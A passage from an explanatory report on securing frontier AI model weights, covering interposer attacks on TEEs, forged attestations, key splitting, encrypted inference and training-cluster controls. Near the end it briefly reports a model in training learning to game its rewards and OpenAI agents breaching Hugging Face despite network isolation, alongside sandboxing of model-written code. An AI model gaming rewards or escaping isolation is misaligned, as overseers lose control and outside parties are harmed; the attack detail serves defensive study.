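| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

The average performance loss is 3.9%. NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance, but only two of the fourteen results were that good. At the worst result, a lab would need about 8% more GPUs to serve the same number of tokens. That is a lot of money for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing, though it's small compared with the cost of losing the model.

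Most of the slowdown comes from sending instructions to the GPU. The CPU has to encrypt each instruction, which takes about as long for a small job as for a large one. Many small jobs therefore lose more time than a few large ones. NVIDIA reduced the loss by changing two popular programs for running models so that they send work in larger batches and copy results in the background. A lab with its own inference software would have to make similar changes to expect similar results.

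NVIDIA says it also measured the delay before the first token, but the results table leaves it out. The test covers steady running, not start-up. Encrypted transfers to the GPU are slower than ordinary ones, so loading two terabytes of weights may take noticeably longer, which matters if a lab often starts new servers.

Confidential computing also has drawbacks that speed tests don't measure. NVIDIA warns in its operations guide that confidential computing is incompatible with some features of CUDA, its platform for programming GPUs. With older versions of one common virtualisation program, the server also needs twice as much memory as its virtual machines can use.

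### Spying on encrypted memory

A CPU's TEE keeps its encrypted data in the server's main memory, which consists of modules plugged into slots on the motherboard. Someone can fit a small device called an interposer between a module and its slot to record or alter whatever passes between the processor and the memory.

An interposer that only reads memory traffic sees encrypted data, but an attacker can still learn from it because the encryption is deterministic. SC Media reports that Intel and AMD use AES-XTS, which produces the same ciphertext each time the processor writes the same value to the same address.

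If a program keeps writing either 0 or 1 to one address, someone watching the connection sees only two ciphertexts, say 9F and 3C. Once they work out which is which, they can read every later value there without the key. Intel's statement on *TEE.fail* (2025) describes this as building a dictionary from ciphertext to plain text. The method works on data with few possible values, which cryptographic programs often handle while using a secret key. Weights are much more varied, so copying terabytes of them this way would probably be far harder than recovering a key.

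Nertney and Mandakolathur call repeated ciphertexts on the PCIe link "unacceptable" because an attacker could learn from them. NVIDIA prevents them there by changing the nonce. The same data can still produce repeated ciphertexts while it is in the CPU's memory. Giving every block of memory a fresh nonce would prevent this, but the processor would have to store and look up an enormous number of nonces.

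Academic researchers published three interposer attacks in autumn 2025. According to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), WireTap came from Georgia Tech and Purdue, and Battering RAM came from KU Leuven and Birmingham. The WireTap researchers then extended their work to the newer DDR5 memory in *TEE.fail*.

| Attack | Access needed | Equipment cost | Processors affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
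| Battering RAM | Brief access to the motherboard | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Read, altered or replayed protected data |
| WireTap | Physical access | At most $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Read predictable data in protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Physical access and control of the operating system's kernel | About $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory | Extracted attestation keys |

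Battering RAM is the only one of the three attacks that changes the traffic between the processor and memory. Its interposer behaves normally while the server starts, so it passes the start-up checks. The attacker can later flip a switch to make it redirect the processor's requests to memory that the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). A lab that tests a server only on delivery could therefore approve one with an interposer already inside. KU Leuven says that Intel and AMD had fixed the same team's earlier attack, BadRAM, in software, but that the underlying hardware was still vulnerable.

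TEE.fail is more important for AI because it affects the processors used in servers with current GPUs, including Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6. The attack also worked against AMD's "ciphertext hiding", a feature meant to stop software from looking for repeated ciphertexts. It could be carried out during an ordinary maintenance visit. It takes three minutes according to Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, or about 15 according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum.

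The TEE.fail and Battering RAM results have held up so far. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a technical primer, lists both among the papers of the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the field's main conferences.

### What a forged attestation is worth

The TEE.fail researchers could use the extracted key to sign an attestation for a TEE that didn't exist. According to the forum post, they made an Intel TDX attestation with nonsensical measurements that passed verification at Intel's highest trust level, "UpToDate".

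The forgery also defeated the protection on GPUs. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers said an attacker could use the keys to compromise NVIDIA's confidential computing and run AI workloads without a TEE. NVIDIA's verification service checks a report signed by the GPU and measurements from the CPU's TEE. An attacker can combine a genuine GPU report with forged CPU measurements, so the attack didn't have to extract the GPU's key or read its memory.

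A forged attestation report would be worse for a lab than a leak from one machine's memory. An attacker whose forgery contained the approved loader's measurement could get the key to the weights from the lab's KMS. If they also had a copy of the encrypted files, they could decrypt the whole model on any computer. Encryption on PCIe and NVLink would not prevent this, because the weights would not cross those links during the attack.

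The attacker might not need a server from the lab's data centre. They could buy one with the same model of processor, extract its key and use it to sign a forged attestation. A lab can block this by keeping a list of the individual processors it uses and rejecting attestations from all others, even if the signatures are valid. The attacker would then need access to a machine with a listed processor.

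Some attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) describes a software attack on Milan, the third generation of AMD's EPYC server processors. The researchers first ran their own code on the small security processor inside the chip, then exploited faulty access controls to read the root seed that AMD combines with the firmware version to derive the chip's attestation key. Someone with the seed could therefore sign as though the machine had the latest security fixes when it didn't. Newer AMD processors may not have these flaws. A lab can refuse to release keys to Milan machines, but only if it knows about the attack and updates its policy.

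Researchers have been finding such problems for years. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, includes CacheWarp, a 2023 software attack that defeated AMD's protection against tampering, and TDXdown and Heckler, two 2024 attacks on Intel TDX. It also lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing changes in encrypted memory. Attackers may therefore be able to get weights directly as well as through keys, although the timeline doesn't give the models' sizes. Vendors can often fix software attacks with an update. Interposer attacks are harder to fix because they exploit a weakness in the memory encryption built into the chip.

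### "Out of scope" in a rented data centre

Intel and AMD don't dispute that the interposer attacks work, but they say TEEs were never meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. According to the forum post, Intel didn't assign TEE.fail a vulnerability number, and a microcode update can't fix Intel's memory encryption. AMD planned no firmware update. SC Media also reports that neither company intends to issue mitigations.

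The reply accurately describes the companies' threat models, which Keysight agrees have always excluded physical attacks. But it doesn't fit well with how the industry describes the technology. The Confidential Computing Consortium says a TEE should keep out people with physical access to the hardware. In August 2025, NVIDIA's Nertney and Mandakolathur listed "protection against basic physical attacks" as a goal, giving interposers on PCIe and DDR memory as examples of such attacks. They placed only "sophisticated" physical attacks out of scope. Two months later, TEE.fail showed that a DDR memory interposer costing about as much as a laptop could defeat the protection.

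The vendors' reply may be acceptable to a lab that owns its building and employs the guards, because the lab can lock the servers in cages, film the corridors and require two people for every repair. If a lab instead rents virtual machines from a cloud company, the company's technicians can open the servers and its administrators control the host's operating system. Together, these employees have the access that TEE.fail requires, and they are among the people the lab wanted protection from.

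Renting whole machines is somewhat safer, because the lab controls the operating system and the provider controls the building, so an attacker has to get past both. But repair contractors, the server's manufacturer and anyone who handled it in transit may also have had a chance to install something.

Weights become harder to protect as the number of servers grows. When a TEE protects users' conversations, compromising one server exposes only the conversations on that server. But every server that runs a model needs all of the model's weights or the key to them, so compromising one server in ten thousand may be enough to steal the model. An attacker can therefore target the data center with the weakest security or the technician who is easiest to bribe.

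Governments are starting to consider where frontier models may run, and it is easy to confuse administrator access with physical access. In December 2025, six weeks after the TEE.fail announcement, Jang told the US Department of Commerce that confidential computing on accelerators can protect weights overseas even when local operators or state actors have physical access. The published evidence contradicts this for anyone who can open the server, though the claim is reasonable for people who can only log in.

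A TEE is still useful in a rented data centre. A hacker who takes over the operating system from another country can't install an interposer, and an administrator who could once have copied the weights remotely now has to visit the machine or recruit someone who can. Guards, cameras and tamper-evident seals might detect that visit. A TEE therefore reduces the number of people a lab has to trust, but the lab must still trust the company that owns the building.

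RAND's stricter standard requires protection against physical attacks at SL4 and above, and RAND noted in 2024 that GPUs didn't provide it. A system relying on processors that TEE.fail broke doesn't meet that requirement without some other physical protection.

### What SL5 would require of a chip

Thiergart and colleagues conclude that today's commercial accelerators fall short of their draft SL5 standard. Its main requirements compare with NVIDIA's hardware as follows:

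| SL5 requirement | NVIDIA's current position |
|---|---|
| Built-in root of trust, key storage and attestation | Present: each GPU has a private key from the factory |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Present on Blackwell for up to eight GPUs, and reportedly across the Vera Rubin rack |
| Accelerator decides what the host may read | On Blackwell, depends on the CPU's TEE |
| Accelerator runs only authorised code | On Blackwell, depends on the CPU's TEE |
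| Protection against physical tampering | Excludes sophisticated physical attacks |

The draft contains little about TEE.fail, but the attack is a good reason for the third and fourth requirements. If the accelerator enforced its own rules and received the weights' key directly, a forged attestation from the CPU would gain the attacker nothing. Under the draft, an accelerator must also cut off the host's access to a region of memory before decrypting anything there, and must finish encrypting the results before restoring that access. Accelerators must check one another's identity without relying on the host.

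Tamper protection would have to cover both the processor cores and the memory, since the weights are unencrypted in both. A chip might erase its secrets when it detects an intrusion. Thiergart and colleagues also want chip companies to guard against tampering during design and manufacturing, because an attacker who alters the chip at the factory can build in a way to bypass the other protections. Labs would inspect critical parts before use, for example with X-rays.

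Signing each program wouldn't be enough to control what runs on the accelerator. Suppose a lab approves one program that copies data between two parts of GPU memory and another that sends finished answers to the host. Both are harmless in normal use. A compromised host could use the first to copy a block of weights into the space for answers, then use the second to send it out. The draft calls this a composition attack and says current products have no mechanism to prevent it.

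Thiergart and colleagues see two promising solutions. One is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend accelerators. Users don't have to trust the CPU, and the accelerator controls access to its own memory. Its firmware also checks the order of tasks, so the host can't rearrange approved programs into a harmful sequence. The other is to fuse many small operations into a few large programs and verify that none of them can leak data, alone or in combination. A lab could do this without waiting for a chip company, but its software would become more complicated.

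Both methods suit inference better than research. A finished model runs the same operations for every token, so engineers can list the permitted sequence in advance. Researchers, however, keep changing what they run, and the draft does not settle whether either method is practical for training, fine-tuning or studying a model's internal workings.

Even if accelerators don't rely on the CPU, the server's main memory would still be exposed, and users' questions may pass through it. *SecDDR* (2022) proposes putting a secret key in each memory module so the module can prove its identity to the processor and both can detect altered or replayed messages. This should help against an interposer like Battering RAM's. It's less clear that it would stop one that only reads memory traffic, as in TEE.fail. Memory manufacturers would also have to adopt it, and they have less to lose from a stolen model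 than the labs do.

In *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads*, Egan says chip and cloud companies are developing the protocols for AI hardware with little input from the wider security community. She asks outside experts to work on faster attestation and key management, secure connections between accelerators, and protection for accelerator memory.

Time may be the biggest constraint. New security features take years to reach a finished chip, so Thiergart and colleagues tell labs to approach vendors while the architecture can still change. The draft lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time for the task force's 2028 or 2029 target.

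## How are the keys protected, and can a model run without decrypting its weights?

Tamper-proof accelerators would not help a lab that lost control of its keys. In envelope encryption, the key management service (KMS) uses one master key to encrypt each model's data key. A thief who has copied the master key and the lab's encrypted files can decrypt every model on an ordinary computer, without passing an attestation check.

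### From generation to destruction

A master key begins as 256 random bits. Nobody can find it by trial and error if the bits are truly random, but faulty generators have made otherwise sound systems insecure. From 2006 to 2008, a mistaken edit to a cryptographic library limited the Debian version of Linux to about 32,000 different keys of a given type and length, so an attacker could try them all. A lab can reduce this risk by generating the key inside a hardware security module (HSM), which gets its randomness from physical noise.

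The HSM then keeps the key and unwraps data keys on request. Many HSMs erase their keys if someone opens the case, but an intruder with permission to send requests can have the HSM unwrap the data keys one by one without opening it. The lab therefore also has to limit who may send requests.

The lab should replace the master key from time to time, in case someone has copied it unnoticed. Rewrapping the data keys with the new master key is quick, but finding them all is harder. A data key in a forgotten backup can be unwrapped only with the old master key, so if the lab destroys that key too soon, it loses the backup.

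The master key needs a backup too, because an HSM can fail or be destroyed in a fire. Without a backup, the lab could lose access to weights that cost more than $100 million to train. A second HSM in another city can take over quickly. Hackers can't reach a copy kept in a safe, on paper or a storage device, but whoever opens the safe has the key. Splitting the key among several people, as certificate authorities can do with their root keys, avoids this problem. OpenAI mentions one way to split a key, Shamir's secret sharing.

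A lab can also destroy a key to make every encrypted copy of the weights unreadable, including copies it has lost track of. This works only if the lab destroys every copy of the key, including backups, and nobody has kept the data key or the decrypted weights. Because a mistake is irreversible, Amazon's KMS makes customers wait at least seven days before it deletes a key.

### Splitting a key into shares

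Adi Shamir published his method for splitting a key into shares in 1979. In a 2-of-3 scheme, any two of three people can rebuild the key. The key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each person's share is another point on that line. It takes two points to determine the line, so one person can't find the key alone.

Suppose the secret is 9. The lab works modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. It picks a random slope, say 5, and calculates 9 + 5x for each person:

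- First share (x = 1): 14
- Second share (x = 2): 19, which leaves 2
- Third share (x = 3): 24, which leaves 7

If the second person loses their share, the other two still have the points (1, 14) and (3, 7). The slope is (7 − 14) / (3 − 1), or −7/2. Modulo 17, −7 is the same as 10, so the slope is 10/2 = 5. The secret is the line's value at x = 0, which is 14 − 5 = 9.

The first person can't learn anything about the secret from the 14 alone, even with unlimited computing power. The secret could be 0 with a slope of 14, 1 with a slope of 13, and so on through all 17 possibilities, which are equally likely. If the lab had cut the key in two instead, each person would know half of it, and losing either half would destroy the key.

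Real systems use a prime large enough for a 256-bit key. To require three people instead of two, the lab uses a parabola, because determining a parabola takes three points.

### Using a key without assembling it

Shamir's method protects a key in storage, but rebuilding it on one machine lets anyone who controls that machine copy the key. Threshold cryptography avoids this by letting the holders use their shares without combining them.

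It works most naturally with public-key encryption. In some systems, decrypting a message involves raising a number c from the message to the power of the private key. If the key is 9, someone has to calculate c⁹. The first and third holders can do this together with the shares above:

1. The rule for recovering the secret from these two shares is 10 × first share + 8 × third share, modulo 17. The numbers 10 and 8 depend only on which holders take part.
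2. The first holder calculates 10 × 14 = 140, which leaves 4, and sends out c⁴.
3. The third holder calculates 8 × 7 = 56, which leaves 5, and sends out c⁵.
4. Anyone can multiply the two results to get c⁹.

With c = 2, the holders send out 16 and 32, and the product is 512, or 2⁹. Neither sends its share, and nobody has to rebuild the 9 to use it. In this toy example, anyone can work out the first share from 16, because 16 is 2⁴. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around and numbers so large that no known method on an ordinary computer can recover the exponent.

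An insider who administers one of the three machines can copy its share but can't decrypt anything with it. Nor can they block decryption by switching the machine off, since the other two are enough. The machines can also generate the key jointly, so that no one has to know the whole key at the start.

They can also replace their shares without changing the key. Adding 3x to the line turns the shares 14, 2 and 7 into 0, 8 and 16, and the line still crosses the axis at 9. A spy who copied the first share before the change and the third after it has points from two different lines, and can't work out the key from them.

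All this assumes that the machines are independent. If one administrator maintains all three, or they run the same flawed software, an attacker may take two shares as easily as one. Threshold cryptography also doesn't prevent a request that the holders wrongly approve. Even when everything works, the loader receives a complete data key and decrypts the weights in memory. To remove that exposure, the server would have to compute with weights it can't read.

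### Multiplying a matrix under encryption

A language model spends most of its time multiplying matrices of weights by numbers derived from the user's input. If one row of a matrix is (2, 1) and the input is (4, 5), the result for that row is 2 × 4 + 1 × 5 = 13. With homomorphic encryption, a server can compute an encrypted 13 from encrypted versions of 4 and 5.

In a toy version, the user picks a secret key of 7. To encrypt a number, the user chooses a random number a and a small random error, and sends the pair (a, 7a + 100 × number + error):

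- 4 becomes (31, 619), with an error of 2.
- 5 becomes (50, 849), with an error of −1.

The server multiplies the first pair by 2 and the second by 1, then adds the results to get (112, 2087). The user subtracts 7 × 112 from 2087 to get 1303, divides by 100 and rounds to 13. The server has done the multiplication without learning the input, the result or the key.

The extra 3 in 1,303 comes from the errors, which make the key hard to work out. The errors grow with every calculation and would eventually make the answer impossible to recover. Fully homomorphic encryption can run calculations of any length because it includes a slow step, called bootstrapping, that reduces the errors. It can also multiply two encrypted numbers, which a language model has to do when it relates the words of a prompt to one another.

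CKKS, the scheme used in most recent work, can add and multiply but can't directly calculate an exponential or a square root, so engineers replace these functions with long polynomials. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found that calculating such functions took more than 70% of the time when an earlier system generated text. It moves some of these calculations to a second encryption scheme, which uses the encrypted number to look up an encrypted answer in a table prepared in advance.

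### How slow encrypted inference is

The best recent results are for Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, less than a hundredth the size of a trillion-weight model. Researchers measure reading the prompt separately from generating each token of the answer.

For the first stage, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a compiler that divides the work among several GPUs. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rearranges the encrypted data so that the server has to convert the weights less often. For the second stage, *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) stores encrypted results from earlier tokens and reuses them, as ordinary inference does.

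| Result | Work on Llama-3-8B | Hardware | Time | Hidden from the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | Read 128 tokens | 1 H100 | 94.5 seconds | User's input only |
| You and colleagues | Read 128 tokens | 8 H100s | 25.3 seconds | User's input only |
| Fan and colleagues | Read 128 tokens | 1 H100 | 366.4 seconds | User's input only |
| Yu, Soto and colleagues | Generate one token | 1 A100 | 1.61 minutes | User's input only |
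| Yu, Ding and colleagues | Generate one token after 512 | 1 A100 | 5.18 minutes | User's input only |

The last two results conflict. Yu, Ding and colleagues reran Cachemir and got 8.16 minutes per token, five times the original figure. Their own result of 5.18 minutes is an improvement only if the rerun figure is right. The two papers share several authors, and both report about 4.25 hours per token for Cachemir on a CPU, so the discrepancy seems to come from the GPU code. The best current time is between one and a half and five minutes per token.

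An ordinary A100 can read its memory at about two terabytes per second, so it can read the model's 16 gigabytes of weights in about 8 milliseconds, which is roughly the time it needs to generate one token for one user. By this estimate, encrypted inference is between 12,000 and 40,000 times slower. With encryption, an answer of 400 tokens, or about 300 words, would take between 11 and 35 hours.

A TEE slows inference by only a few per cent. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports a 4–8% slowdown on an H100, which shrank as the workload grew.

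Encrypted inference is getting faster. An earlier system called THOR took 602 seconds to run BERT-Base, a small language model from 2018, on an A100 GPU. A later implementation of THOR's method by You and colleagues takes 24.6 seconds on the same kind of GPU. Speed doesn't rise in proportion to the number of GPUs, because many steps have to wait for others. On Llama-3-8B, eight GPUs were only about four times as fast as one.

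Encrypted models seem accurate enough. Yu, Ding and colleagues found that encryption raised Llama-3-8B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by an average of 1.6%. Fan and colleagues tested their polynomials without encryption and found a loss of about 1%, but their draft doesn't yet give a figure for the encrypted model.

### Whose secret homomorphic encryption keeps

None of the systems in the table would stop someone who broke into the server from taking the model, because the server holds the weights unencrypted, just as it held the 2 and the 1 in the example. Fan and colleagues say they don't protect the server's weights. Yu, Ding and colleagues and Yu, Soto and colleagues both aim to keep the weights confidential, but only from the user, who wouldn't receive them from an ordinary online service either.

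A lab could in principle reverse the arrangement by encrypting the weights with its own key and giving them to a cloud company. The company's server would multiply the encrypted weights by the input, and only the lab could decrypt the answer. If the input were encrypted too, every multiplication by a weight would combine two encrypted numbers, which is slower than multiplying an encrypted number by an unencrypted one.

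Memory would be another problem. Cachemir needs hundreds of gigabytes for Llama-3-8B's weights, even though it converts them to a suitable format without encrypting them. Encryption would roughly double that, because an encrypted value in CKKS has two parts instead of one. Many of the largest open models also save time by using only some of their weights for each token. A server working on encrypted data can't determine which weights to skip, so it might have to use them all.

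### Splitting the calculation between servers

Multi-party computation (MPC) spreads a calculation over several machines, none of which sees the secret data. It splits each secret number into random shares instead of encrypting it. To hide the input (4, 5), the user could split 4 into 9 and −5, and 5 into 3 and 2, then send (9, 3) to server A and (−5, 2) to server B. With the weights (2, 1), server A gets 2 × 9 + 1 × 3 = 21 and server B gets 2 × (−5) + 1 × 2 = −8. The user adds these to get 13.

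In this version both servers know the weights. A lab can split the weights into shares too, but then the servers have to multiply two hidden numbers, which they can't do separately. They need some random numbers prepared in advance. Suppose they want to multiply a hidden weight of 2 by a hidden input of 4, and already hold shares of 7, of 3 and of their product, 21. They reveal the differences 2 − 7 = −5 and 4 − 3 = 1, which give nothing away because the 7 and the 3 are random. The answer is

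21 + (−5 × 3) + (1 × 7) + (−5 × 1) = 8

Each server can calculate its share of this sum from the values it has. The servers must use new random numbers for every multiplication, so they have to prepare and store a large number of them.

*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) reports one of the fastest systems of this kind. Two servers, each with one GPU, run GPT-2 on 128 tokens in 1.07 seconds. GPT-2 is a 2019 model whose smallest version has about 124 million weights. The servers exchange 0.78 gigabytes of data and use up 11.9 gigabytes of keys prepared in advance. An ordinary GPU needs a few milliseconds for the same job, so the two-server system is probably a few hundred times slower.

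A realistic network would widen the gap. The team estimates that BERT-Base slows from 1.15 seconds to 3.36 seconds over a local network and 9.94 seconds over a long-distance one.

FuseFSS treats the weights as public unless someone combines it with a method for splitting them. It also assumes the servers follow the protocol and don't pool their shares.

Larger models are much slower. *PUMA* (2023) was an early system for LLaMA-7B, which has 7 billion weights. It splits the work among three parties and is designed to protect both the model and the input. A comparison in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) reports that MPC takes about five minutes per token on this model, and that a two-party system called BumbleBee takes about eight. For two other systems, it reports about 285 gigabytes of communication with Iron and about 60 with BOLT.

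At five minutes per token, MPC is about as slow as homomorphic encryption, but it comes closer to what a lab wants because the lab could split its weights between two cloud companies, and a thief who broke into only one would get random numbers. Breaking into both might be too hard for a criminal group, but a leading intelligence agency might be able to do it.

### Proving which model produced an answer

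Keeping data secret doesn't ensure that the server ran the right model. A company could charge for its best model and secretly use a cheaper one. The company can use a zero-knowledge proof to show, without revealing the weights, that a particular model produced an answer.

The company first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without disclosing them, much as a hash identifies a file. After running the model, it writes the whole calculation as a long list of equations linking the weights, the input and the output. The verifier checks a few random combinations of these equations rather than every equation, and a false answer would almost certainly fail these checks. The company adds further random values so that the checks reveal nothing about the weights.

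Proving an answer still takes far more computation than producing it. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) reported in *zkLLM* that a proof for a model with 13 billion weights took just under 15 minutes and was smaller than 200 kilobytes. In 2025, a system called zkGPT produced a proof for GPT-2 in less than 25 seconds. Proofs probably take less computation now, but a company would be more likely to prove a random sample of its answers than all of them.

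A regulator could use such proofs to check that a lab is still serving the model it submitted for testing. Unlike an attestation, the proof doesn't depend on an honest chipmaker. But it doesn't prevent theft, because the computer that makes the proof needs the unencrypted weights. A thief with an exact copy could also produce valid proofs.

### Encrypted weights stolen today

A spy who can't decrypt stolen files can keep them and wait for better computers, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". The main worry is quantum computers, which can do certain calculations much faster than ordinary machines. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that breaks RSA, Diffie–Hellman and elliptic-curve cryptography, which were the standard public-key methods for decades. No known quantum computer is large enough to use it on real keys.

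AES-256, the cipher that would normally protect the weights themselves, is much safer. The best general quantum attack reduces the search from 2²⁵⁶ steps to about 2¹²⁸. At a trillion steps per second, that would still take about ten billion billion years.

A spy would therefore try to intercept the data key on its way to the server. When a loader starts, the KMS encrypts the data key with the loader's one-time public key. A spy could record this exchange and copy the encrypted weights from cloud storage. If the loader uses an older public-key method, a quantum computer could later derive its private key, which would let the spy recover the data key and decrypt the weights without attacking AES. A spy who has only the encrypted weights and a data key wrapped with AES-256 would gain very little from a quantum computer.

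The Diffie–Hellman exchange between a server and an NVIDIA GPU has the same weakness if someone records the traffic inside the server. The threshold scheme above would also fail, because Shor's algorithm can find the exponent in c⁴. Shamir's shares would remain safe, because one share of a 2-of-3 scheme contains no information about the key.

In August 2024, NIST standardised ML-KEM as a replacement for the vulnerable key exchanges. Its security depends on small hidden errors like those in the homomorphic example, and nobody has published an efficient quantum attack on it. Engineers often combine it with an elliptic-curve exchange so that an attacker has to break both. A typical ML-KEM public key is 1,184 bytes, compared with 32 for an elliptic-curve key, but the extra size makes no practical difference when the server is about to load terabytes of weights.

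Finding all the old cryptography is harder, because a lab has to check its network connections, the way it releases keys to loaders, any backups encrypted with public keys, and the signatures on its software and attestations. It can update much of this in software, but it may have to replace HSMs or processors that have an older method built in. In a 2024 draft, NIST proposed phasing out the vulnerable methods by 2035.

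Labs should move key release to post-quantum cryptography before signatures, because a spy who records a key exchange now could break it once quantum computers arrive, even if the lab has since re-encrypted its weights with a new key. A lab can replace its signature systems any time before then, since a forged signature is useful only while someone still accepts it.

How much this matters depends on how long the weights stay valuable. A model stolen in 2026 will probably have no commercial value by the time anyone can decrypt it this way. It could still be dangerous if it can help people build weapons or has memorised private data. A lab has good reason to switch before it starts sending out the keys for such models.

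## How is a training cluster protected while researchers use it?

A training cluster is the large group of connected accelerators where a lab makes its models. Unlike a finished model, which is a fixed file that one approved program loads, a model in training keeps changing, and so does the program that uses it. The lab also has to guard the weights against people who need them for their work.

Training adjusts the weights continuously, and labs save copies called checkpoints so that they can go back if something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company saw signs that Mythos Preview, a model in training, was learning to game its rewards. It threw away three days of training and resumed from a checkpoint that predated the problem. A lab that saves a checkpoint every three hours for 90 days accumulates 720. The late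 ones are nearly as valuable as the finished model, so a thief needs to steal only one of them.

Researchers also edit the training code every day. Each edit changes the program's hash, so a key management service (KMS) that releases a key only to programs with approved hashes would refuse the key after every edit. Many researchers study the model's internals, for example by recording the numbers that pass between its layers. In reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and a program scores the attempts, the cluster may run code that the model wrote, so the lab has to contain the model as well as protect it.

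### OpenAI's architecture in 2024

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* describes how the company handled these problems in June 2024. OpenAI has changed parts of the system since, so the post is useful mainly as history.

OpenAI's clusters ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and used Kubernetes to assign work to the machines. Researchers logged in through Microsoft's identity service, which looked for unusual logins. They requested access to sensitive resources through AccessManager, a service OpenAI had built, which sent each request to the approvers named in that resource's policy. Access to storage containing weights required approval from several people. Permission expired after a set period unless someone renewed it.

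People tend to ask for broader permissions than they need because finding the right narrow role is tedious. OpenAI had GPT-4 suggest specific roles that would give researchers the access they wanted. A human still checked the suggestions in case the model had picked the wrong role.

Kubernetes restricted what each program could do on its machine and where it could send data. OpenAI blocked outgoing connections by default and kept a short list of permitted Internet destinations. Some riskier tasks ran in gVisor, which puts an extra layer between a program and the operating system.

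OpenAI also allowed exceptions when research needed them, with other controls to compensate. It kept its detection methods secret, and although an outside firm had tested the environment, the post doesn't include the results. The list of protections for weights begins with "may include". The post describes the system's design but doesn't show how consistently OpenAI applied it.

### Access to the weights

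Anthropic described a similar approval rule, which it calls two-party control, in its 2025 report on ASL-3, the level of its safety framework that required stronger protection for weights. An employee who needs access to weights authenticates with a physical security key, gives a reason, and gets a second person's approval at the time of the request. The access then expires automatically. A hacker who has taken over one employee's account still has to fool or compromise someone else to get the weights.

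According to Anthropic, by February 2026 users of its privileged cloud accounts had to log in again every hour. Users could log in to systems containing weights only from company-managed devices, and those systems rejected sensitive operations from outside approved networks. These measures were meant to prevent a thief from using a stolen login on their own computer.

These rules are weaker against insiders. Anthropic classes anyone who has lasting access to systems that process weights, or can request temporary access, as a "sophisticated insider", and it doesn't claim that ASL-3 stops such people. This includes everyone entitled to use the approval system. A second approver may still deter them, but a researcher with a plausible reason will normally get permission.

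Training jobs also need access to the weights, and because a job reads and writes them for weeks, nobody can approve each read. A researcher who can change the code of a job that already has permission may be able to get the weights without asking for access. A security effort that Anthropic began in April 2026 reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights.

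A stricter solution is to let researchers use the weights only through an interface that doesn't give them access to the file. This is fairly easy if they just want to send the model questions, but harder if they want to study what it computes internally. Suppose a model has 100 layers and passes 16,000 numbers between them for each token, at two bytes per number. Recording all of them takes 3.2 megabytes per token, so a study of a million tokens would produce 3.2 terabytes, more than the two terabytes of a trillion-weight model. Some of these recordings could also reveal the weights, because someone with enough examples of a weight matrix's inputs and outputs can solve for the matrix.

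The interface therefore has to keep the recordings inside and return only small results, such as averages or graphs. The researcher's analysis code then has to run close to the weights, so the lab has to confine that code too. Anthropic was still recruiting someone to test how well researchers could work this way.

### Code, suppliers and buildings

An attacker who can't get permission to read the weights can try to change a program that has it. Anthropic requires each change to its most sensitive code to be cryptographically signed by the person or system that made it. Named teams are responsible for critical parts, and some changes need extra reviews. Anthropic also uses Claude to help review routine changes. This saves time, but it gives an attacker another reviewer to deceive, and Anthropic is also training that reviewer's successors.

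Reviewed code still passes through a build server, where an attacker could alter it. Anthropic says its build pipeline verifies signatures and uses SLSA, an industry framework for recording which source code and build process produced a program. In 2024, OpenAI restricted who could create or start the pipelines for its infrastructure, and required several people to approve code before deployment. Its systems also compared the infrastructure with the expected configuration, usually several times a day, so an unauthorised change wouldn't last long.

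OpenAI described these rules for infrastructure code. Requiring the same review for every experiment would slow research, since a researcher may write an experiment in the morning and run it that afternoon. If experiments skip that review, they have to run somewhere they can do little harm.

Training also depends on outside software and hardware, so Anthropic scans the software packages its code uses, verifies where they came from, and buys hardware from a restricted list of vendors. OpenAI's infrastructure security engineers are responsible for everything from the firmware to Kubernetes. Secure boot and attestation can keep altered servers out of the cluster.

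Rented data centres complicate this, because the lab doesn't employ the people who run them. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including role-based access, code review by several people, audit logs and protection against insiders. The lab's growth makes this rule harder to enforce. According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company is concerned that new computing capacity keeps coming online at providers with uneven security. In October 2026, Anthropic added platform security and the physical security of data centres to its roadmap. It said both mattered more now that it was building its own data centres and using more servers without a cloud provider's software underneath.

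### Isolation and surveillance

OpenAI had blocked its clusters from reaching most Internet destinations since at least 2024, but its agents still breached Hugging Face in July 2026. A rule against outgoing connections works only if the software that enforces it has no exploitable flaws.

After the breach, OpenAI tightened the isolation of its research clusters. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says that code written by a model, and software that a model's output could compromise, now have to run in a stronger sandbox, a confined environment with limited access to the rest of the machine. OpenAI redesigned the network so that breaking one program or supporting service isn't enough to reach the Internet or another internal network. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable. OpenAI added stronger protection and encryption for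 the weights of Astra, which was then in development, but gave no details.

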